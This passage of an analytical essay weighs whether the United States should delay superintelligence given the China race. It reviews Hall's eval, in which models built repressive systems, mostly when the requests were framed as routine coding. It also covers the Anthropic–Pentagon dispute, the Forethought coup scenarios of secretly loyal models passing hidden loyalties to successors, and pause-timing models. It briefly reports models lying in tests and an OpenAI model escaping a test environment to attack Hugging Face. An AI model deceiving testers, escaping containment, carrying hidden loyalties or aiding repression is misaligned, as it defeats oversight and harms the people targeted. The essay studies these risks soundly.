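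*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found similar patterns of internal activity in R1 and Qwen3, which it labelled "Chinese government alignment". It then tested how strengthening or weakening these patterns affected the models' answers to 30 questions on subjects such as Taiwan and Falun Gong. If a political slant depends on a pattern that researchers can find and adjust, it is less mixed in with the rest of what a model knows.

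However, R1's political restrictions carry over to models that other developers distil from it, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). A foreign company that builds a product on a Chinese model may therefore pass on the Party's restrictions without knowing it. The official DeepSeek app also has filters on DeepSeek's servers that can interrupt or replace an answer, and users cannot remove them.

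The ease of retraining is only partly reassuring about waiting. Users of a Chinese open-weight model are not permanently bound by Chinese censorship. But if a small group can easily remove a political slant, a government with access to the weights of any model, Chinese or American, can add one just as easily, even if the model had none.

### How American companies choose values

American developers write their own rules for their models' values. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Claude should refuse under this constitution to help any person or group gain illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people seek power by fair means, such as elections, or by fraud and coercion. It should also consider whether courts and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they act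 openly.

Anthropic applies its argument about China to its own model. It wants Claude to refuse such orders, as some soldiers and officials have, so that replacing people with AI does not remove this check.

That protection is limited because the constitution also forbids Claude from undermining human oversight by lying to its overseers or sabotaging their work. Claude can refuse an order, but it is not allowed to stop Anthropic from retraining it to obey. Anyone who took control of the company could retrain it too. The constitution also covers only general-access models, so a version made for a government agency could follow different rules.

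OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, is built around a ranking of instructions, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of businesses that build products on its models, then the user's. On politics, the models should be objective by default and should not push an agenda. OpenAI also rules out using them to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance, or erode participation in civic life.

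In each document, a company describes its own product, and it benefits from appearing responsible. Nobody elected the people who wrote the rules, and the companies can change them. But Americans can read the rules, criticise them in public and choose a competitor with different ones. In China, no company can lawfully offer the public a chatbot that rejects the Party's limits.

### What Washington demands

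The US government also has views on what AI should say. In July 2025 President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI.

The order applies only to models the government buys, so companies can still sell other models to the public. That makes it much weaker than the Chinese system, in which the regulator can keep a product off the market. The order could still influence public models, because training and maintaining a separate version for the government is expensive. The administration also decides what counts as neutral.

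A dispute in early 2026 was more directly about obedience. Amodei refused to let the American government use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* recounts that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Democratic governments can also want AI that follows orders without limits set by its developer. Anthropic could refuse publicly, which would be far more dangerous for a Chinese company.

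### Censoring for a ruler and obeying one

The censorship experiments show how models treat ordinary users, but not whom a model would obey if an official's orders conflicted with the law or with its owner's instructions. The claim that China would build authoritarian AI depends mostly on obedience, because a regime could entrench itself by using obedient models to watch, report and punish people.

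Training a chatbot to avoid sensitive subjects does little to prepare it for that work and might even make it less useful. An intelligence analyst tracking dissidents needs frank answers about who they are and what they want. China's content rules exempt systems that are not offered to the public, so a security ministry could use a model with no political restrictions.

Hall came closer to testing obedience in March 2026, when he gave five models 138 scenarios taken from the methods of past authoritarian governments, including requests to build surveillance systems and target critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. In one case DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded people for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised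 protests.

This is some evidence that American developers do more to stop their models from helping a dictator, although Grok's result shows how much that depends on the company. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek's model serves the Party. A model that will design a repressive system for a stranger lacks restraint, but that doesn't show it is loyal to Beijing. The cause may be weak safeguards in general, since DeepSeek's models also complied with most criminal requests in CAISI's jailbreak tests. Hall tested only one Chinese model and used other models to score the answers.

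The difference between Chinese and American models nearly vanished when Hall presented the requests as ordinary programming work. He gave the models software that was plainly meant for repression and asked for a routine change. All five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. A real government would probably make many of its requests this way, so the American models' refusals would protect people less than the results for direct requests suggest.

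A better test of loyalty would give a model a job with a private employer and then send it a conflicting order from a government official. Researchers could vary the official's country and compare how often Chinese and American models obeyed the official instead of the employer. None of the experiments described here did this. Even if a model passed, some people could still retrain it, so trusting the model would require trusting them. The values in today's public chatbots are therefore a poor guide to whom a government's own superintelligence would serve.

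## How much worse would a Chinese lead be than an American one?

A permanent Chinese lead in superintelligence would probably be much worse than a permanent American one. The Communist Party already uses AI to stop opposition before it starts, and China has no free elections or independent courts that could make the Party give up that power. But American checks on power might not survive superintelligence, and a lead of a few months would matter far less than a permanent one. The comparison holds only if the leading country can control its AI.

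### What would it mean to lose?

Panickssery writes in *China Derangement Syndrome* that people who warn about losing to China have at least three different outcomes in mind. China might use AI to overthrow Western governments. It might become so rich and admired that much of the world copies its system. Or it might only make its own government impossible to overthrow.

Panickssery thinks the fear of conquest is unfounded because China is not an aggressive nation. But China's past conduct is weak evidence of how it would use a lead in AI, since it has never been strong enough to attack the United States without fear of retaliation. It might behave differently if the lead removed that fear.

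The third outcome would be terrible for many of China's 1.4 billion people, but an American lead might not prevent it. The Chinese Communist Party does not need the world's best AI to watch China's citizens. If Chinese developers stay months behind American ones, the Party will get the tools to entrench itself soon after the United States could have built them. An American lead would protect people in China only if the United States used it to keep such AI out of the Party's hands or to bring down the Chinese government, which could lead to war.

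### The case that a Chinese lead is much worse

The Chinese government has already built a version of the surveillance state that people fear a Chinese lead would bring. Since late 2016 it has subjected the 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims of Xinjiang to mass arbitrary detention, forced indoctrination and limits on movement and religion, according to a 2019 report by Human Rights Watch. The organisation cites credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million people in camps. It also examined a phone app that connects police and other officials to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a surveillance system that flags people for detention. Officials still had to collect information for the system and make the arrests.

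Newer systems automate more of the work. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) describes how AI is turning Chinese state control into a "precision instrument" for managing the population and targeting groups at home and abroad. ASPI is an Australian research institute partly funded by the country's defence department. In *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, Yeung reports that the Chinese government uses AI to predict public demonstrations and monitor prisoners' moods.

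A shortage of human watchers has limited police states, and more capable AI could make up for it. A good enough model could search every conversation a security service had recorded and identify people who were becoming discontented, so the police could visit them before anyone had organised anything.

A superintelligence that obeyed the Chinese state would in practice obey a small group, or Xi Jinping alone. Xi has led China since 2013, and no court or legislature there can overrule the Party's leaders.

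Another argument that a Chinese lead would be worse is that it could make moral errors harder to correct. Over the past few centuries, societies have extended rights to peasants, women and ethnic minorities, often after long campaigns against the people in power. If today's morality still contains errors that large, a good future depends on people being free to point them out. The Party suppresses such campaigns. The obstacle is its system of government rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage and has free elections and open debate about values.

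This loss could be very large and still hard to notice. Citizens of a rich, peaceful country under permanent Party rule might be content and never find out what a freer society would have discovered. One participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the* reports that people who prefer an American lead worry mostly about this long-run loss, and less that a Chinese lead would make an AI takeover more likely.

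### Would a secure regime still repress people?

Scott Alexander doubts that a ruler with superintelligence would put people in camps. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against someone who controlled a technological singularity, a burst of AI progress so fast that life afterwards is hard to imagine. If the Chinese government felt completely safe, it might tolerate complaints, protests and religious services that it now treats as threats.

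A permanent Party government with a superintelligence might also make its people rich. Central planners have usually done worse than markets, partly because no government office can gather all the knowledge spread among millions of buyers and sellers. A superintelligence might be able to gather much more of it. It could at least warn its owners against a blunder like the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's 1958 industrial campaign, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. So daily life for most people might be fairly good.

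But fear of revolt is only one motive for repression. The indoctrination in Xinjiang also aims to make people think alike, and AI would make that easier. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* suggests that AI could enforce loyalty to the Party better than human officials can. Dictatorships have seldom relaxed much once they were secure. Even if China's did, the next leader could reverse the decision, and nobody could stop him.

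### Why some people doubt that America would be better

In April 2025, someone who was a citizen of neither the US nor China asked on the forum LessWrong why people assumed AGI would be better in American hands. The resulting debate, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, exposed a weakness in the usual argument: American elections and rights mainly protect Americans. A Kenyan or a Brazilian, for example, would have no vote in either country.

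Some participants preferred China for economic reasons. One argued that the gains from American productivity over the past 50 years had gone to the very rich while workers' wages stagnated, and that Beijing controlled its capitalists and would share the wealth from AGI more equally. Another replied that Xi campaigns for "common prosperity" but opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that in recessions he has preferred investing in strategic industries to helping consumers. Both arguments extrapolate from today's policies to an economy in which AI does most of the work. Supporting everyone might then be much cheaper, but governments would also depend less on their citizens' labour and taxes, so they would have less reason to do so.

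The essay *China won't win the AI race* is more sceptical of Washington. Its author, a citizen of an American ally, would still slightly prefer an American victory but does not think a Chinese one would be much worse. The author points to American sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court and on Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories. With AI, a government could automatically apply such sanctions to anyone, anywhere, whose activism or opinions it disliked. American voters might hardly notice if the people punished were foreigners.

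Opinion outside the two countries has moved against the United States. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 36 countries and found that people in 25 of them viewed China more favourably than the United States, and people in 22 had more confidence in Xi than in President Trump. The median share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 48% to 36% in a year, while the share for China rose from 38% to 46%, according to The New York Times' *Global opinion shifts towards favouring China over the US, poll finds*.

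Most people do not trust either government much. Gallup's 2025 surveys of more than 130 countries found median approval of 36% for China's leadership and 31% for America's (Ray, Vigers and Ritter, 2026, *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*). In 45% of the countries, more people disapproved than approved of both leaderships.

These polls are a poor guide to what either country would do with superintelligence. People were probably judging recent foreign policy, and their view of the United States changes with its president. Gallup's figure for American leadership was 49% in 2009, under President Obama.

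The United States still does better on a more relevant question, whether a government respects its citizens' personal freedoms. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) found that more people said this of the American government than of the Chinese government. But the gap is closing, mainly because the American figures have fallen sharply. In Sweden, the share who said this of the United States fell from 61% in 2021 to 27%. In Mexico, 35% now say it of China and only 20% of the United States. If the United States gained power over the rest of the world, it could not assume that people elsewhere would see its rule as legitimate.

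### Would elections, courts and competition still work?

The strongest reply to these doubts is that Americans can correct their government. Participants in the LessWrong debate pointed to voters, courts, a free press and independent organisations as ways to do so. One argued that elections would give Americans a few chances to change course after AGI arrived but before anything became permanent, while China might get none. American politics could also shift very quickly if AI took many people's jobs.

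China has changed direction without elections, moving from a planned economy towards markets after Mao's death in 1976. But people had to wait for Mao to die, and a ruler with superintelligence might make his policies outlive him.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has already tested American courts and competition. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic excluded only mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

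Amodei (2026) explained the two refusals on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a full picture of each person's life, across the whole population. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought that they might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved.

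Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so his limit on surveillance protected Americans but not the foreigners the LessWrong debaters had worried about. Anthropic also benefits commercially from looking principled, although here it risked losing a large customer.

According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to drop Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force the company to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He pointed out that the last two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. The government then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

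The Pentagon's position can be defended on democratic grounds, because voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but not the heads of AI companies. If armies come to depend on AI, a company that can restrict or withdraw it will have great power over them. Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit if the law allows the surveillance he described.

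Courts have split on Anthropic's supply chain risk designation. On 28 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that the government had no real basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model and wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised it.

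A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a designation under another law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling still stands, but the appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment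 for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

American courts offer real protection. A Chinese company could hardly sue the army, win even one case and keep criticising the government in public. But American courts are slow. Six months passed between the designation and Lin's ruling. If AI made a seizure of power possible, a judge might rule against it only after it had succeeded.

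Competition helped the Pentagon more than it restrained it. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their technology on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon said seven of them had accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had resisted, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. A government that can choose among several suppliers needs only one to agree to its terms. Having several suppliers does reduce a different danger, that a single company could control all the AI the armed forces depend on.

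Even this protection might not last until superintelligence. A participant in the discussion of *China won't win the AI race* expects the US government to take over the AI labs as they get close, as it surely would have taken over any private companies building the first nuclear bomb.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Court rulings matter in all these disputes because people obey them. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought explained how AI could remove that safeguard. Coup plotters have always needed many people to help them, or at least to stand aside, and AI could replace those people just as it could replace a dictator's police.

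A president could replace human staff with AI that obeys him personally, even when his orders break the law. A company executive could secretly train a model to be loyal to the company or to the executive, and the armed forces might then adopt it without discovering that loyalty. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

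Davidson and colleagues suggest training models to respect the law no matter who gives the orders, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest AI. The United States could adopt these rules, and its courts and press could help expose violations. But a president who wanted obedient AI would have good reason to resist the rules, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government can punish a supplier that insists on limits.

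The same methods would work in China. Senior Party officials have some reason to prevent their use, since a leader with perfectly loyal machines could dispense with his colleagues too. Still, a Chinese leader faces far fewer legal and institutional constraints than an American one.

An American lead therefore offers a chance of avoiding permanent dictatorship but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a Chinese lead would certainly end in permanent dictatorship, and an American lead had a one in five chance of ending in one just as bad. The American lead would then keep four-fifths of the advantage it would have if it were certain to avoid dictatorship. At even odds, it would keep half. Nobody knows the real odds, but an American lead would lose its whole advantage only if the United States was as likely to become a dictatorship as China is to stay one.

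### How a lead could become permanent

A decisive strategic advantage gives a country power over its rivals, while lock-in means that a government or a set of values stays in place far into the future. A country can have one without the other. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. A government could also lock in its rule at home without being able to conquer other countries.

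To get a decisive strategic advantage from AI, the leading country would first need models that sped up research so much that rivals could not keep pace by copying. It would then need to turn that research into working weapons, hacking tools and surveillance systems, and to produce enough of them. Finally, it would have to be both able and willing to disarm or defeat its rivals before they caught up.

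If all this happened, the leading country could prevent every other country from building comparable AI, which would remove the threat of defeat from outside. At home, obedient machines would protect the ruler from mutiny, as Aschenbrenner fears. The last difficulty would be the ruler's death, but a superintelligence could keep enforcing his instructions afterwards, or medical advances could keep him alive much longer.

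A regime needs to be extremely stable to last permanently, because small risks add up. If it has a 1% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, that chance rises to about 90%, but its chance of lasting a thousand years is only about 37%. Permanent lock-in would require AI to remove almost every cause of collapse, including coups, revolts, foreign wars and succession disputes. Superintelligence may make that possible, but no government has come close.

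### Could the leader really dominate everyone?

Aschenbrenner's model for a decisive advantage is the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The lead in AI is about eight months. For the leader to open a gap of 20 to 30 years in that time, its military technology would have to advance 30 to 45 times faster than usual, it would have to deploy the new weapons just as quickly, and the follower would have to make no progress.

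Iraq had no nuclear weapons either, whereas China and the United States both have them. A country can deter an attack if enough of its warheads would survive to destroy the attacker's cities. A surprise strike that destroyed 98% of a 500-warhead arsenal would still leave ten warheads. A superintelligence might find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, disable the enemy's communications or design much better missile defences. But the leading country could not test the whole plan in advance, and a single mistake could kill millions of its people.

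Nuclear deterrence is the best reason to doubt that a lead of months would let either country rule the other. It would do less to protect countries without nuclear weapons, and it would not stop hacking, bribery or economic pressure. Deterrence could also fail more dangerously, because a country that believed its rival would soon be able to disarm it might attack while its own weapons still worked.

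The need for factories also slows down whichever country leads in AI. AI can design a drone in minutes, but people still have to mine the metals, build the plant and make a million drones. One commenter on *China won't win the AI race* thinks industrial capacity is the most likely source of a large military advantage from AI, followed by better intelligence and targeting, but expects nuclear deterrence to hold in both cases.

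The same commenter thinks industrial automation gives China a better chance than most people assume. China has more factories to automate, so it could gain more military and economic power from its AI even if it were behind in AI research. The essay's author replied that the United States would find the political will to industrialise, and that AGI could supply the know-how it lacked. That is plausible within ten years but much less so within eight months, so having better models would not guarantee that the United States was more powerful than China.

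Armies also take time to adopt new tools, because they have to test them, train people to use them and rewrite their plans. The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows that politics can interrupt the process. AI that does most of this work itself would shorten the delay, but commanders might hesitate to rely on a system that nobody has used in a war.

A lead could also be lost to copying. In *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower*, Gwern asks what the United States would do after reaching AGI first by a year, or two at most. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible and have a good idea of how to build it. They would hurry to imitate or steal it before the United States could use its advantage against them. To make its lead permanent, the United States would have to stop them, perhaps by sabotage or force. Many supporters of the race never say whether they would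 want that.

None of these objections proves that a decisive advantage is impossible. AI that improved itself fast enough might get around all of them with technology nobody has yet imagined. But the objections apply to a Chinese lead as much as to an American one, and anyone who argues that a Chinese lead of a few months would be permanent needs an answer to each.

### If the lead is temporary

A participant in the LessWrong debate argued that people very rarely face a choice between AGI in the United States and AGI in China, though they often discuss the two as if the world would get only one. More often, a decision affects whether China gets AGI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after. A pause that was too long might reverse the order, but both countries would probably still have it within a year or so of each other.

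In that case, most of the long-run argument against a Chinese lead no longer holds. The Party would entrench itself at home a few months earlier than it otherwise would have. Americans would still have elections and their own AI, and some societies would still be free enough to change their morals. Whether those societies stayed free would depend more on how they governed their own AI than on which country built advanced AI first.

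The months of Chinese superiority could still be very dangerous. Beijing could steal secrets, install backdoors in foreign computer networks and sell surveillance systems to other dictators. An American government with a similar lead could do most of these things too, and people in countries it treats as enemies would have reason to fear it. But the Chinese lead would clearly be worse for Americans and their allies.

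Some of the harm would outlast the lead. If China used its advantage to seize Taiwan, the island would not become free again just because American developers caught up a few months later. Catching up might also take them longer, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, would be under Chinese control or no longer operating.

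## When does the risk of waiting outweigh the risk of haste?

Waiting can lower the chance that American developers lose control of their own AI, but it can raise the chance that China builds superintelligence first. If a delay would cut the risk of losing control from 20% to 10%, it could be worth accepting roughly a 15% chance of a Chinese lead. If the delay would make AI only slightly safer, it is worth hardly any risk of a Chinese lead.

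### The arithmetic

Give a future in which one's own side builds superintelligence and keeps control of it a score of 1, and loss of control a score of 0. The comparison then needs five numbers:

- p is the chance of loss of control if one's own side builds now.
- w is that chance if it waits and is still first.
- q is the chance that waiting lets the rival be first.
- r is the rival's chance of losing control.
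- v is the value, on the same scale, of a world the rival controls.

Building now is worth 1 − p. Waiting is worth 1 − w if one's own side is still first and (1 − r)v if it isn't, so waiting is better when

(1 − q)(1 − w) + q(1 − r)v > 1 − p.

Solving for q gives

q < (p − w) / (1 − w − (1 − r)v).

The numerator is the safety gained by waiting, and the denominator is what one's own side loses if the rival builds advanced AI first. The numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

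| p | w | r | v | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 42% |

In the first case, building now is worth 0.8. Waiting is worth about 0.83 if there is a 10% chance that a rival takes the lead, but only about 0.77 if that chance is 20%.

The second case differs only in how bad a Chinese-controlled world would be. Someone who thinks it would keep 70% of the value of an American-controlled one can accept nearly twice the risk of a Chinese lead. But even someone who thinks it would be as bad as loss of control (v = 0) should wait if q is below 11%. If they think it would be worse than that, v is negative, and at v = −1 the limit on q is 6%.

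In the third case all the risks are higher, and waiting looks much better because it removes more danger and because the rival would have a 50% chance of losing control of its AI. If the rival did lose control, it wouldn't matter who had built the AI.

Chinese safety practices have little effect on the first case, though much of this debate is about them. Even if China were certain to lose control of its AI, the limit would fall only from 15% to 11%.

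### What if the rival might be first anyway?

So far the formula assumes that one's own side will certainly be first if it doesn't wait. If the rival still has a chance q₀ of being first in that case, building now is worth (1 − q₀)(1 − p) + q₀(1 − r)v. This is less than before as long as one prefers one's own side to be first.

If q₀ is 10% in the first case, waiting is better as long as the rival's total chance of being first is below 23%, up from 15%. Blaming waiting for the whole chance of a Chinese lead therefore makes waiting look worse than it is.

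However, ten of those 23 points were already there, so waiting can add only 13. That is slightly fewer than the 15 in the original case, because extra care helps only if one's own side builds advanced AI first. If q₀ is 30%, the limit on the total is 40%, so waiting can add only ten points.

### How likely is loss of control?

Nobody can measure p, so people have to rely on judgement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. Median forecasts for human extinction are often around 5%. In an older survey, the estimated risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Roussel and colleagues use 15% in their model.

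The heads of AI companies give figures in the same range or avoid giving one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Sam Altman says it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls it "probably non-negligible". They have reasons both to overstate and to understate the risk, since a frightening figure makes their products sound powerful but also invites regulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard disaster as almost certain.

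These figures are only rough guides to p, which is the risk if American developers go ahead now. Most of them cover AI in general, no matter who builds it or when. The big survey is also three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

The spread matters a great deal because two people who agree about everything to do with China could still disagree about waiting if their estimates of p differ. Suppose waiting halves the risk, the rival's risk is a quarter higher than one's own, and v is 0.3. The limit on q is then roughly three-quarters of p. Someone who puts p at 5% should accept less than a 4% chance of a Chinese lead, while someone who puts it at 50% should accept up to 39%.

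None of these estimates covers w, the risk that would remain after a delay. The formula depends on the difference between p and w, so a high p is no reason to wait if the extra time would not lower the risk.

### What does extra time buy?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to model the value of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year. The next table applies four of his rates to the first case above, with a pause of eight months, about as long as the current American lead.

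| Yearly fall in risk | Risk after 8 months, starting from 20% | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 2% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 11% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 21% |

At a rate of 10% a year, even a small chance of giving China the lead rules out the pause, but at 50% a year, the pause is a good bet if the lead is reasonably secure. Bostrom chose his rates to cover a wide range of possibilities, and nobody has measured the real one.

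He expects progress to be fastest just after developers have built an AI capable enough to be dangerous but before they put it to wide use, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. Before that, they have to guess which methods will work on a system that doesn't exist yet. In the main version of this model, risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next year. Once the easy problems are solved, the rate drops to 10% a year or less.

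On those assumptions, an eight-month pause would lower a 20% risk to about 12.5%. Halving the risk would take 21 to 26 months, or about three times the American lead, depending on how far progress slows. So even with this burst of progress, the United States would need a longer lead or some Chinese restraint to get the safety assumed in the first case.

Nora Belrose doubts that a pause would produce much progress, pointing out that researchers have already lived through something like one. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people working on alignment had nothing close to a general AI to study, so they relied on theory and small experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Researchers found the methods that turned hard-to-control language models into useful assistants by working on the models themselves,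 and those methods also made the models more capable. Belrose concludes that it may be impossible to stop progress on capabilities without also stopping progress on alignment.

Her comparison is less convincing now than it was in 2023. Researchers in 2019 had no capable model to study, but in a pause today they would have models that lie in tests and, in OpenAI's case, have broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. They could spend many months working out why, and checking whether a fix for one model also works on another. The comparison is stronger as an argument against a pause of many years, because by then researchers would have learned most of what they could from the existing models.

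Belrose and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to. Belrose objects to a ban on training new models. Bostrom favors being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach dangerous capability quickly and then pause before full deployment.

That plan means building the dangerous system before making it safe. Someone could steal it during the pause, or it could do harm before its release, as an unreleased OpenAI model did when it helped attack Hugging Face.

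Developers could also use a pause to learn how dangerous a system is. In another version of Bostrom's model, they test the AI repeatedly, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This approach does only a few percent better than setting a launch date in advance, because the tests are infrequent and crude. It also requires decision-makers to act on a failed test, which is harder when a rival is close behind.

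Progress on safety takes staff and compute as well as time, and a company could spend a pause polishing its products. It could also speed up safety work without pausing by giving alignment researchers a much larger share of its compute. The best evidence for a pause would be a record of what these researchers achieved in earlier months when they had the staff and compute they asked for.

### What does delay cost?

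Bostrom argues that more people will die if we wait. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a chance x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

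1,400(1 − x) > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This compares launching now with never launching. When people can wait for AI to become safer, the best choice changes a lot. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for a world in which nobody else can launch first:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None |
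| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Delays are longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very quickly, the work is soon done, and if it hardly improves, waiting gains little. The results also depend on how much people value the future. If they care 3% less about each further year, then without any safety progress they should never launch at a 50% risk, whereas in the table they should launch at once.

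The model probably exaggerates the cost of short delays. It gives everyone a constant one in 40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people now alive will not die for decades. With that lower death rate, the same equations lengthen the best delay for a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress from eight months to about 11 years. (Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.)

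A rough count of lives leads to a similar conclusion. About 41 million people die in eight months, or 0.5% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them from its first day, an eight-month delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than half a percentage point. That assumption is generous, since people would still have to make and distribute the treatments. Adding these deaths to the first case in the formula lowers the limit on q only from 15% to 14%. The deaths would matter much more in a delay of decades.

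In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counted only people alive now. If future generations matter too, avoiding extinction becomes far more important than speed, and his 2003 work shows that even very long delays can then be worthwhile. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would cite it as a general case for acceleration. Bostrom apparently replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral standpoint all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complete view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent".

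The people who decide may also gain more from haste than the public does. Bostrom's reasoning implies that old and sick people should prefer an early launch because they may not live to see a later one. This could apply to leaders such as Donald Trump, who is 80, and Xi Jinping, who is 73. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity.

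### How a race changes the risk

The formula treats p as fixed, but developers who fear losing may take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

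In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. They call e enmity, and v in the formula above equals 1 − e. The less a team values a world its rival controls, the more danger it will accept to win.

They calculated how much care each team would take if every team chose its best response to the others. The next table uses their equations for two teams with μ = 1. At that value, dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

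| v | Risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 61% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 49% | 27% |

The pattern in these results is more useful than the percentages, which aren't forecasts because the model assumes that enough care removes all danger. Risk falls as enmity falls, and it is lowest when teams don't even know their own capability. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the top left corner rises from 50% to 80%.

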